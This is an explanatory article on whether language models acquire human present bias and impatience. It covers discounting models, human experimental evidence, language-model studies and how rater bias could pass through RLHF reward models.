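# Whether AI systems inherit human present preference from their training data

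## Human present preference and how language models learn from people

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, then refine it, partly using people's judgments of its answers. People's habits of choice influence both the writing and the judgments. One of the best-studied habits is present preference. Many people choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, and some of them choose the larger, later reward when both are in the future. Language models now give advice on saving, draw up plans and carry out long tasks, so it matters whether they have acquired this preference from people.

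### Time preference, impatience and present bias

In economics, an *intertemporal choice* is a choice between outcomes that differ in size and delay. Laboratory experiments usually offer a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, such as $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The *time preference* of an agent (anything that chooses, person or program) is how much the value it places on an outcome depends on when the outcome occurs. *Present preference* is the behaviour of choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later, whatever the cause.

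Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may be showing *impatience*, which is steep discounting of delayed rewards, or *present bias*, which is extra weight on what happens right now. Everyday speech tends to use one word for both. Delaying both sums by 30 days distinguishes them. An impatient person still chooses the $100, because a day is too long to wait for $10 whenever that day falls. A present-biased person now prefers the $110, since neither sum is immediate, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. Economists call this change a preference reversal. Even a slight present bias can cause one, and a person whose plans stay steady may still be severely impatient.

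Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, avoid the word "bias" for the behaviour in general, because it prejudges whether the person is making a mistake. Their survey of the theory describes several mechanisms that don't involve weak will. Risk is the most instructive. The person who promises the $110 may go bankrupt or disappear. If a promise has a fixed and known chance of falling through each day, a perfectly patient person should discount it at a steady rate. If the person does not know that chance, every day without mishap is evidence that it is low, so they should discount the near future more steeply per day than the far future. Their choices then look like those of a present-biased person, but they have no self-control problem and no wish to restrict their own future choices. Ericson and Laibson also list temptation, distorted perception of time and blurred foresight,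 in which someone who can forecast future rewards only roughly gives them less weight. A program could therefore take the money now without feeling temptation. It might only be allowing for the chance that the later payment never comes.

### Three discounting formulas

Each of the standard formulas turns an amount A and a delay D into a present value V. *Exponential discounting* takes off the same proportion for every unit of delay:

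V = A × δᴰ

The discount factor δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower δ means more impatience. Choices that follow this rule never reverse, as *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) shows. If one reward comes g days after another, the later reward's weight divided by the earlier one's is δ to the power g. This ratio depends only on the gap between the rewards, so it is the same whether the earlier one comes tomorrow or next year.

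*Hyperbolic discounting* takes off a lot for short delays and less and less for each further day:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k is the discount rate, and a higher k means more impatience. At delay D, the value falls at a proportional rate of k/(1 + kD) per day, which starts at k and shrinks as the delay grows. Someone who finds $120 tomorrow exactly as good as $100 today has an *indifference point* of $120 and a k of 0.2 per day. The formula has reversals built into it, so a researcher who fits k to a set of choices measures how steeply the chooser discounts without testing whether the chooser reverses, which will matter for machines.

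The *quasi-hyperbolic* formula, or beta-delta formula, keeps impatience and present bias in separate parameters:

V = A if D = 0
V = β × A × δᴰ if D is greater than 0

The factor β (beta) applies once to everything that is not happening now, and δ then discounts it in the ordinary way. When β equals 1, the formula is plain exponential discounting. A lower β means a stronger present bias.

The table below shows the two choices under each rule, with delays in days. The exponential row uses δ = 0.9, the hyperbolic row uses k = 0.2, and the quasi-hyperbolic row uses β = 0.7 with δ so close to 1 that it can be ignored.

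| Rule | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 91.7 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 100 | 77 | 70 | 77 |

The exponential chooser takes the $100 both times, so its preference doesn't reverse even though it is extremely impatient. The other two switch. In the quasi-hyperbolic row, the $100 today counts in full while the $110 is multiplied by a β of 0.7, so the chooser prefers 100 to 77. When both payments are at least a month away, β reduces both, and the chooser prefers 77 to 70. On day 30, β no longer applies to the $100, so the chooser takes it instead of waiting as planned.

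With δ near 1, a present-biased agent reverses its preference only when the later sum is larger than the earlier one by a factor of less than 1/β. For β = 0.7 and $100 today, the later sum must be between $100 and about $143. The agent would wait for $150 tomorrow, since 0.7 × 150 is 105. A mild bias causes a reversal only when the sums are close. The teaching page *Present bias examples* uses $100 and $110 a week apart, with β and δ both at 0.95. The reversal barely occurs, because $110 next week has a value of 99.28 against 100 today. An experimenter who picks the wrong amounts can therefore miss a present bias.

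The same arithmetic applies to unpleasant tasks. Ericson and Laibson give the example of a person who can exercise or nap. Suppose exercise causes 8 units of discomfort immediately and brings 10 units of health later, with β = 0.7. Exercising today is worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1, so the person naps. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (−8 + 10) = 1.4, so the person plans to exercise then. When tomorrow comes, exercising that day is again worth −1, and the person naps again.

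### How strong the human evidence is

People demand high returns for waiting, a finding about as well established as any in this field. Ericson and Laibson report that Thaler, in the first published experiment of this kind (1981), found that people asked for returns of 20 to 30 per cent a year over delays of three to five years, and 40 to 345 per cent a year over a delay of one month. Dohmen and colleagues later gave a representative sample of Germans repeated choices between money now and money in twelve months, and the median return they demanded was about 30 per cent. These figures show that people are impatient, at least about money, but they do not on their own show that anyone changes their mind as the date approaches.

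The clearest experiments on present preference use things that people consume immediately. Cohen and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen had people choose a snack a week ahead, then unexpectedly let them choose again when it arrived. Participants picked unhealthy snacks 51 per cent of the time for the following week and 83 per cent of the time for immediate eating. McClure and colleagues (2007) gave thirsty volunteers a choice between squirts of juice five minutes apart. About 40 per cent took the earlier squirt when it was available immediately, 30 per cent when it was ten minutes away, and 20 per cent when it was twenty minutes away.

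The dispute is about experiments that use money. People don't consume money itself, and they may receive a payment on one date and enjoy what it buys on another. Suppose an experimenter offers 10 per cent for waiting and the bank pays 5. Someone with savings should wait however badly they want a treat today, because they can buy it from savings and use the later payment to top up the account. Economists call this arbitrage, and if participants do it, their choices reflect the market interest rate and not their patience. Because of this objection, Cohen and colleagues doubt that money experiments measure time preference at all. Ericson and Laibson add that in one such experiment, participants turned down a larger payment two weeks later to get a cheque at once, but only about half had cashed it within those two weeks.

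Still, most participants seem unlikely to be doing arbitrage. A consistent arbitrageur would not turn down 30 per cent a year, which Ericson and Laibson note is higher than almost any credit card's rate. In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) contrast arbitrage with the possibility that people consider the experimenter's offer in isolation and never think of their bank account. Ericson and Laibson cite that work as evidence against the arbitrage account.

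Two meta-analyses estimate the size of people's present bias, as measured by β. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. When they allowed for differences between studies, the average β was 0.98 for money, which they could not distinguish from no bias, and 0.88 for tedious work. They also found modest signs that researchers report present bias more readily than its absence. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered a broader set of 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857), with weaker bias for effort than for things like food.

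Part of the gap between the two figures for money may be due to differences in how soon participants received the "immediate" payment. Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias in studies where participants received it by the end of the session than in studies where they received it later the same day. If people treat a payment a few hours away as a future one, some of the experiments that found no bias did not offer a truly immediate payment.

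The averages also hide large differences between groups of people. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, had 697 students at Chinese high schools make the same choices twice, once a week ahead and once on the day. They estimated β at 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. The bias was at least as strong for money as for food, although arbitrage should hide it for money. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, found nearly the opposite with 73 students in a Bavarian canteen. On the day, their participants chose unhealthier main dishes but healthier desserts, so whole meals were no less healthy than the ones ordered a week before. Their choices over money also clustered around consistency. The canteen study is small, and a full menu lets people compensate in a way that a choice between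 an apple and a chocolate bar does not, but it is still a reason not to assume that the snack result always holds.

The evidence suggests that people are present-biased on average, slightly for money and more for consumption. The bias varies too much between populations for a single number to describe humans in general.

These findings matter for language models because researchers test them almost entirely with money. At the pooled β of 0.938 for money, $110 tomorrow is worth about $103 today, so the average person waits rather than taking $100 now, and reverses only if the later sum is below about $107. At 0.75, the figure for other rewards, the same person takes the $100. A model that exactly copied average human choices over money would therefore show plenty of impatience but very little present bias, so a lack of reversals over money does not show that a model differs from people. The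 sums in these tests are also hypothetical, though that may matter less than it seems. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) found no significant difference in β between real and hypothetical choices in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, an earlier version of their meta-analysis. However, those hypothetical choices were made by people, who have real expenses and experience of waiting.

### How a language model learns from people

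Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly written by people, such as web pages, books, forum threads, news and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the right token would have been a little more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

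To predict text well, a model must learn in detail what people tend to write, though nobody tells it at this stage what to value. Given the words "I could wait a year for the bigger payout, but", a pretrained model has to assign probabilities to the ways real writers finish such sentences. Depending on what came before, it can finish the sentence in the voice of a payday lender or a pension adviser.

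*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with good answers that people or other models have written to a range of requests. They train the model to predict those answers, just as it learned to predict web pages.

In the next stage, a *rater* reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Raters are slow and expensive, and later training needs far more judgments than they can supply, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a rater would choose. A standard statistical formula converts the raters' comparisons into scores for individual answers, and the reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

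In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant model writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, since a model trained on the score alone tends to find answers that score well but that people don't like. The assistant drifts towards whatever the raters systematically liked, whether for good reasons or bad.

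Some of the training signals in post-training don't come from human raters. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward the model when a checker confirms the answer or the code passes its tests. They also have models judge other models' answers against written principles. People have less influence in these cases, but they wrote the principles, and the judging model learned from human text in pretraining. "Human data" is therefore hard to define, because a developer can remove the raters from a pipeline and still include their kind of judgment indirectly.

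### What "inheritance" can mean

Someone who says that a language model inherited present preference from people could be making any of three claims, and evidence for the weakest does not establish the other two.

In the weakest sense of inheritance, the model's choices merely resemble people's. A researcher can check this by putting the same questions to both, but the resemblance can have many origins. A system that correctly allowed for the unknown chance of a broken promise would discount the near future more steeply than the far future, even if it had never seen a human do so. A model might also recognise the choice between $100 and $110 from a textbook and repeat the answer reported there, without showing the same pattern elsewhere in its behaviour.

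A stronger claim is that the resemblance depends on human data, so the model would choose differently if people had written or rated differently. Testing this requires comparing models that learned from different data, or at least changing the data and checking whether the choices change, because questioning a single finished model can't settle it. If a model trained on the words of unusually patient people chose the $100 just as often, that would be evidence against the claim.

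The strongest claim is that a particular kind of data or stage of training produced the preference. The source might be financial advertising in the pretraining text, for example, or raters who liked answers that offered quick benefits. To show this, a researcher has to change only the suspected factor, or measure the same model before and after the suspected stage. This is difficult, but developers who want to change the preference need to know its source, because cleaning up the pretraining text will do little good if the preference came from the raters.

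All three claims can be true of impatience but false of present bias. A model could have learned from people to choose to wait only for a high return, yet never abandon a plan to wait.

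## How time preferences could pass through training text

Any time preference that a model acquires in pretraining has to come from patterns in the text, and at least four kinds of pattern could contribute. People write about choices they made and advise others what to choose. Researchers publish the results of discounting experiments. Writers mention some sums of money mostly in connection with the future and others mostly in connection with today. Text of every kind also contains numbers, which a model has to represent before it can compare two rewards. The last two patterns could give a model a time preference even if nobody had ever written about waiting for a reward.

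Training on text alone can produce some biases in choice. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* found one in a model without post-training, although that bias concerned how options compare with their alternatives, not time.

### Choices and advice

The simplest possibility is imitation. People write about the loans they took out, the pensions they cashed in early and the bonuses they held out for. A model that predicts such writing well has to learn how often people in each situation wait. If people wrote about their choices in the same proportions as they made them, the model would end up with something like the average human time preference.

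Hardly anyone writes about the evening they spent $30 on a takeaway instead of saving it. Personal-finance columnists repeatedly tell readers to start saving early and leave the money alone, while advertisements for credit encourage them to spend now. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a training corpus favours waiting and how much favours taking the money now, so the direction of the effect is unknown, and a model could be more patient than the people whose writing it learned from.

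The wording of a question probably affects which of this text influences the answer. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told models to assume they were survey participants and pick an option. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a user choosing between one sum now and another later asks, "What should I choose?" The most likely continuation of the survey question is what participants tend to pick, while the most likely continuation of the user's question is what advisers tend to recommend. If these differ, the same model will look impatient in one test and patient in the other.

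There is also direct evidence that models don't simply mirror behaviour, though it comes from choices between gambles, not between earlier and later rewards. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted people's choices in 9,831 problems from a large collection of human decisions. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. The study compared the predictions with a simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with what people actually chose.

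Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be partly responsible. Blog posts, news articles and books are revised to remove mistakes, so the people in them seem more sensible than real people are. Readers and writers also tend to overestimate each other. In a second task, people and models inferred a stranger's preferences from the stranger's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. On this account, a model inherits people's theory of how people behave rather than the behavior itself, and for time preferences that theory would be the belief that a sensible person waits.

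The editing explanation is a conjecture, since nobody trained a model on unedited text for comparison. Step-by-step reasoning may also explain much of the result. Without it, GPT-4o's predictions were noisy and had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rational rule. Perhaps a model that writes out its reasoning just calculates each option's expected value and predicts the option with the highest, regardless of what it has learned about people. A small result counts against this. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans do. The arithmetic is the same for monkeys, so the predictions must have depended on some assumption about who was choosing.

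More recent models may reflect human preferences more closely. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' answers to questions about preferences become more human-like as the models become larger or more advanced. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) finds that GPT-5.4's choices between pairs of life stories help predict which life an American would prefer.

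### Differences between languages

If text passes on a time preference, a model trained on several languages might show a different one in each. Goli and Singh looked for this in 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, focusing on how languages mark the future. A German speaker can say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while an English speaker normally needs "will" or "going to". Earlier research had found that speakers of languages with weak future marking, such as German and Mandarin, save and plan more than speakers of languages with strong marking, such as English and Spanish.

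Goli and Singh asked the questions in 22 languages, ten that mark the future weakly and twelve that mark it strongly. The earlier reward was always 1,000 tokens in a month (a made-up currency, to avoid differences between real ones). The later reward came one to 36 months after that and paid interest of 5 to 200 per cent a year. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 per cent of the time, and about as often at 5 per cent interest as at 200. Standard discounting formulas can't describe choices that don't depend on the size of the reward, so they estimated discount rates only for GPT-4. It chose the later reward 16 per cent of the time, but its choices varied with the interest rate.

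The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for GPT-4's yearly discount rate, estimated by assuming exponential discounting with some randomness in the choices. At a rate of 200 per cent, for instance, a dollar received in a year is worth about 33 cents today.

| How GPT-4 answered | Weak future marking | Strong future marking |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 171.5% to 194.8% | 194.8% to 221.0% |
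| Reasoning first, then choice | 120.6% to 136.7% | 130.1% to 147.0% |

GPT-4 was slightly more patient in languages with weak marking, as speakers of those languages are said to be. At the midpoints of the intervals in the top row, a token received a year later is worth about 35 per cent of its face value with weak marking and 32 per cent with strong. The intervals in the bottom row overlap. Individual languages differed far more than the two groups did. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29 per cent of the time in Malay and 4.9 per cent of the time in Russian.

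In absolute terms, GPT-4 discounted the future much more steeply than people do. The human studies that Goli and Singh use for comparison all put the yearly discount rate below 100 per cent. Even with dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4's rate in English was about 119 per cent, compared with 4 to 30 per cent in earlier experiments with people. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so these figures don't show how impatient current models are.

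The comparison between languages remains interesting because it comes close to varying the training text while keeping the model the same. But too much else varies with the language, including who writes in it, what they write about and how much of their text a developer collects. Several of the languages that mark the future weakly, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, are also close relatives, so they hardly count as separate evidence. Another copy of GPT also translated the questions, which may have affected the answers.

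Grammar seems unlikely to explain the difference between languages. Banerjee and Urminsky varied verb tense within English, so that other differences between languages couldn't affect the results. Across nine studies with 3,744 people, they found that tense can affect choices, but mainly when nothing else indicates the timing. Goli and Singh stated the timing in every question. If GPT-4 treats tense as people do, tense should have had little effect on its answers, and the difference probably came from something else, such as what people write about money in each language. Goli and Singh's study also can't show whether text passes on present bias, because the earlier reward was always a month away to keep present bias from interfering.

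### Published experiments

Models have also learned from the research literature. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents paid in four weeks and a gradually shrinking amount paid in one week. It switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. When asked why, it called this a common pattern in which people often show hyperbolic discounting.

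The answer doesn't explain the choice, because one switching point gives a rate for only one three-week gap, and every formula in the literature can fit a single gap. It does show that the model has learned to associate the term with this kind of question. A model's own account of its reasons can't establish whether what it learned affected the choice, but the possibility makes it risky for researchers to reuse a well-known experiment.

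*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* tests several known ways that the presentation of a choice changes people's patience.

| Effect | What people do | Do the models do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | They are more patient about larger sums. Someone may take $10 now over $15 in a year, but wait for $1,500 in a year instead of taking $1,000 now. | Yes |
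| Sign | They discount losses less steeply than gains. Someone may take $100 now over $120 in a year, but also prefer paying $100 now to paying $120 in a year. | Yes |
| Hidden zero | They are more patient when the offer spells out what they won't get: "$5 today and $0 in two weeks" instead of "$5 today". | Yes |
| Decimal | They are more patient about sums such as $11.72 than about round sums such as $11.00. | No |
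| Shape of discounting | They discount hyperbolically. | No, exponentially |

The hidden-zero effect is asymmetric in people. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of someone who finds £100 today exactly as good as £120 in 25 weeks. Rewording the first offer as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks" makes that person prefer to wait, but rewording the second as "£0 today and £120 in 25 weeks" changes nothing. According to the paper, the zero in the first offer draws some attention away from the present, while the zero in the second has no effect because anyone thinking about a payment in 25 weeks has already imagined the weeks without payment before it.

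According to the framing study, the two failures to match people suggest that the models are not just repeating published findings. A model that was imitating the literature should show both hyperbolic discounting, the most famous result in the field, and the decimal effect.

The missing decimal effect is weak evidence for this. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes three experiments on decimals and attributes them all to one group of researchers, so a model could have learned the famous findings and missed this one. The exponential discounting is stronger evidence, because a model almost certainly encountered hyperbolic discounting in its training text. But it doesn't show that the models got their discounting from somewhere other than text. They may have learned it from finance textbooks, mortgage guides and spreadsheet tutorials,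 which all teach the exponential present-value formula, rather than from writing about psychology.

### Associations between money and time

The framing study proposes a different source for the effects. A language model represents each token as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training tends to give similar directions to words that occur in similar company. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

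cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the framing study, the embeddings of large sums of money were closer than those of small sums to the embeddings of words about delay and the future.

Ordinary writing could produce the magnitude effect in a model even if none of the writers expressed an opinion about waiting. A sum like $300,000 turns up near mortgages, inheritances and retirement, and $4 near a coffee that someone is about to drink. If the model learns to associate large sums with the future, it would lean more towards the delayed option in a question about $300,000 than in one about $4.

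So far this is a correlation between where words lie in embedding space and what models choose. To show causation, a researcher would have to shift the embedding of a sum of money towards or away from the future and see whether the model's choice changes. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) did something similar for word associations in general, shifting a word's embedding along one scale of meaning and measuring how the model then rated the word on other scales. Those ratings changed in proportion to the cosine similarity between the scales. Associations in embedding space can therefore change how a model rates a word, but the experiment did not involve choices over time.

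Associations can also shift a model's choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky investment. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' stated estimates of the odds. If time preferences work the same way, a model could calculate present values correctly and still choose the option with the lower one. However, this experiment tested choices about risk, and the associations came from images, not training text.

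A simpler experiment on the magnitude effect would hold the ratio between the two rewards fixed and change only the sums. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* builds its questions this way, multiplying both amounts by the same factor. A model that chooses by proportion will answer the same way at every scale. Even this design wouldn't quite isolate word associations, because the absolute gap between the rewards grows with the scale. A $5 gap between $10 and $15 becomes a $500 gap between $1,000 and $1,500. People seem to care about this gap. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect* found that they show less of the effect when the wording emphasises the relative difference. Rewording a model's questions in percentages, with the sums unchanged, would help to separate the influence of the absolute gap from that of word associations.

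The framing study also suggests that some human biases may come from how language is organised. In people, however, self-control is a strong rival explanation for the magnitude effect. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* used magnetic stimulation of the brain and traced the effect to part of the prefrontal cortex, a region that psychologists associate with self-control. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) instead derives both the magnitude and the sign effect from the rate of reward that an agent has experienced in the past. A model has neither a prefrontal cortex nor past earnings, so if it shows the same effects as people, they may well have a different cause.

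### Numbers

A model could even discount like a human merely because it represents numbers badly. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially but perceives long delays as shorter than they are, so that a delay of D days feels like ln(1 + kD)/k days, where ln is the natural logarithm. If it discounts at a rate of k per day of felt delay, a reward A is worth

V = A × e^(−k × ln(1 + kD)/k) = A / (1 + kD)

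An agent whose only peculiarity is that it compresses large numbers would discount the future hyperbolically, so it would reverse its choices as the dates approached. Some evidence suggests that language models represent numbers in roughly this way, as people do.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that language models mix up the size of a number with its spelling. For example, 100 is closer to 99 in size but closer to 900 in spelling, since only one digit differs. Telling a model that it was dealing with integers reduced the confusion but didn't eliminate it, and the confusion led to wrong answers in a realistic decision problem. An experimenter could easily mistake such an error for a time preference.

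The most thorough test of training on numbers alone used a model called Arithmetic-GPT. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained it from scratch on a million computer-generated equations, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. The model had about 10 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and its training data contained no sentences or human choices.

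In one version of the training data, all numbers within the allowed range were equally common. In another, each number was about as common as it is in real life. Small payments far outnumbered large ones, as in debits from British bank accounts, and probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, as in the phrases English speakers use for them. Zhu and colleagues also made a corrupted copy of each dataset by randomising the signs of the answers.

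They then froze the model and wrote the options from real experiments as arithmetic expressions, so a reward in 30 days became the amount multiplied by a daily discount factor raised to the power of 30. They gave the model the expression for each option and for the difference between the two, and extracted its embeddings. They then fitted a regression that used the embeddings to predict how often people had picked each option. The table shows the percentage of variance in people's choices that each method explained. "Fitted" means on the data used to fit the method, and "held out" means on choices the researchers had set aside.

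| Basis of the prediction | 221 people, fitted | 221 people, held out | 12,906 people, fitted | 12,906 people, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 67.8 | 57.1 | 95.5 | 83.7 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 64.0 | 56.7 | 96.1 | 81.5 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers, spoiled answers | 60.7 | 55.3 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 10.8 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 50.4 |
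| LLaMA-3-70B, embeddings of the question in words | 66.5 | 52.7 | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, embeddings of the arithmetic | 69.3 | 54.9 | 96.0 | 87.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, its own choices | 4.0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53.4 | – | 36.1 | – |
| Difference in present value | 41.7 | – | 26.1 | – |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 60.6 | 58.7 | 94.0 | 84.9 |

A model trained only on arithmetic made better predictions than the hyperbolic formula and roughly matched LLaMA-3, a general-purpose model trained on a vast amount of text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that human-like biases in language models may come from the training task, the architecture and numerical reasoning, without human language.

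That conclusion needs some care, because Arithmetic-GPT never chose anything. The predictions came from a regression that the researchers fitted to human choices. It used three embeddings of 320 numbers each, while the hyperbolic formula has only a few adjustable parameters. In the larger dataset, embeddings from an untrained model explained 50.4 per cent of the variance in held-out choices. Training on arithmetic raised this to 83.7 per cent, but the flexibility of the regression evidently accounts for a good part of the success.

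A model can contain the information needed to predict people's choices without acting like them. LLaMA-3's embeddings explained 98 per cent of the variance in the larger dataset, while its own choices explained 3 per cent.

The researchers also supplied the discounting, so any impatience in the daily figures was there before the model received them. They fixed the discount factor at 0.85 a year and treated 0.99 a day as its equivalent, but at 0.99 a day, less than 3 per cent of a reward's value is left after a year, rather than 85 per cent.

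In the result most directly relevant to present bias, Zhu and colleagues compressed the embeddings of discount factors for 0 to 30 days into a single dimension. The embeddings from the model trained on realistic numbers roughly followed a hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.08, which is within the typical human range of 0.01 to 0.1 for small sums. The embeddings of money were also distorted, with the value of gains growing as the amount to the power of 0.42. If a model chose by that curve, $110 would seem only about 4 per cent better than $100, and the model might refuse to wait for a premium that it would accept if it read the numbers correctly.

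It is doubtful whether distortions like these affect choices. The version trained on evenly spread numbers had less human-like curves, yet its embeddings predicted people's choices over time almost as well. LLaMA-3's curves were also less human-like. The models in the framing study discounted exponentially, which would be unexpected if a hyperbolic sense of delay guided their choices.

Arithmetic-GPT is the only one of these experiments in which researchers controlled the training data and deliberately varied it, so it supports causal claims that the others can't. Training on arithmetic caused the improvement in prediction, and human prose wasn't necessary for it. The training data still reflected human life through the bank debits and the English phrases for probability, but their realistic frequencies added little to the predictions of choices over time. In a further test with the larger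 dataset, a model trained with the bank-debit values explained 83.7 per cent of the variance in held-out choices, while one trained with values even more heavily skewed towards small sums explained 85.9 per cent. A resemblance between a model's internal representations and human choices is therefore poor evidence that the model learned its time preference from what people wrote.

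## How present preference could pass through human ratings

Post-training can change whatever time preference a model picks up from text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between the model's answers. If they give too little weight to what an answer does for the user later, the reward model will learn the same bias, and reinforcement learning will push the assistant toward it. The mathematics of RLHF is simple enough to trace how a biased judgment would affect the assistant, but it is much less certain whether raters have this bias.

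### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a student asks a model for help with a statistics exercise. Response A gives the finished solution. Response B explains the method and leaves the last steps to the student. A is worth 6 to the student now and 2 later, when the exam comes. B is worth 3 now and 7 later. A rater who counts both periods in full values A at 8 and B at 10.

Raters don't always pick the response they value more, since they misread, hurry and waver. The Bradley-Terry formula, the standard description of such choices, gives each response a score r and makes the choice depend on the difference between the scores:

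P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, the rater picks each with probability 50 per cent, and the rater picks a response that leads by 2 points 88 per cent of the time. If the scores are the values above, A trails by 2 points, so the rater picks it with probability logistic(8 − 10), or about 12 per cent.

A rater with a β of 0.5 halves the value of everything that comes later. For this rater, A is worth 6 + 1 = 7 and B is worth 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, so the probability of picking A is logistic(0.5), or about 62 per cent.

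The reward model's training data doesn't include the numbers 6, 2, 3 and 7. It contains the student's request, the two responses and a label for the one the rater chose. Training adjusts the model's scores until the formula gives the observed labels the highest possible probability, a method that *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes as the standard first half of RLHF. If 62 per cent of the labels favour A, the best fit puts A ahead by about 0.5. Labels from unbiased raters would have put B ahead by 2. The formula has no term for when a benefit arrives, so the scores don't separate the rater's discount from the quality of the response, and B gets the lower score.

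### Why more ratings don't help

With 100 ratings from people who halve later value, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 10,000 ratings, it runs from 0.46 to 0.54. The extra ratings make the estimate much more precise, but the reward model still wrongly scores A as better.

Careless ratings do far less damage. Suppose the raters have no present bias, but a fifth of their ratings are coin flips. They then pick A about 20 per cent of the time instead of 12, and B's lead in the fitted scores shrinks from 2 to 1.4. Coin flips move the split for every pair towards 50 per cent but can't move it past 50, so with enough ratings the fitted scores still rank the options correctly.

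In practice some raters will be more biased than others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates the effect of mixing them. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people whose probability of picking A is higher by δ, the overall probability of picking A rises by f × δ, however many ratings the developer collects. In the student's case δ is about 0.5. If one rating in five comes from a biased rater, the share for A rises from 12 to 22 per cent, and biased raters would have to supply about three quarters of the ratings before A won a majority.

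Raters also tend to work in groups, for the same contractor and under the same instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments in a cluster, their ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. A developer who treats the raters as independent will therefore be overconfident in the result, though the clustering doesn't change the size of the average bias. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for this kind of work.

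Developers usually test a reward model on ratings that they held back from training. Those ratings come from the same pool of people, so the test won't reveal the raters' present preference, and the reward model that best reproduces it will score highest.

### How strong the bias would have to be

Halving later value is a severe bias. If a rater gives later value a weight of w, A's lead over B is (6 + 2w) − (3 + 7w) = 3 − 5w, so A scores higher only when w is below 0.6. At 0.75, the pooled estimate of people's β for rewards other than money, B leads by 0.75 points and the rater picks A 32 per cent of the time.

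A bias of average human strength therefore doesn't reverse the ranking of this pair. It reverses only pairs in which one response's immediate advantage is between 75 and 100 per cent of its later disadvantage. The two responses in such pairs are fairly close in overall value, so the wrong choice does the user comparatively little harm.

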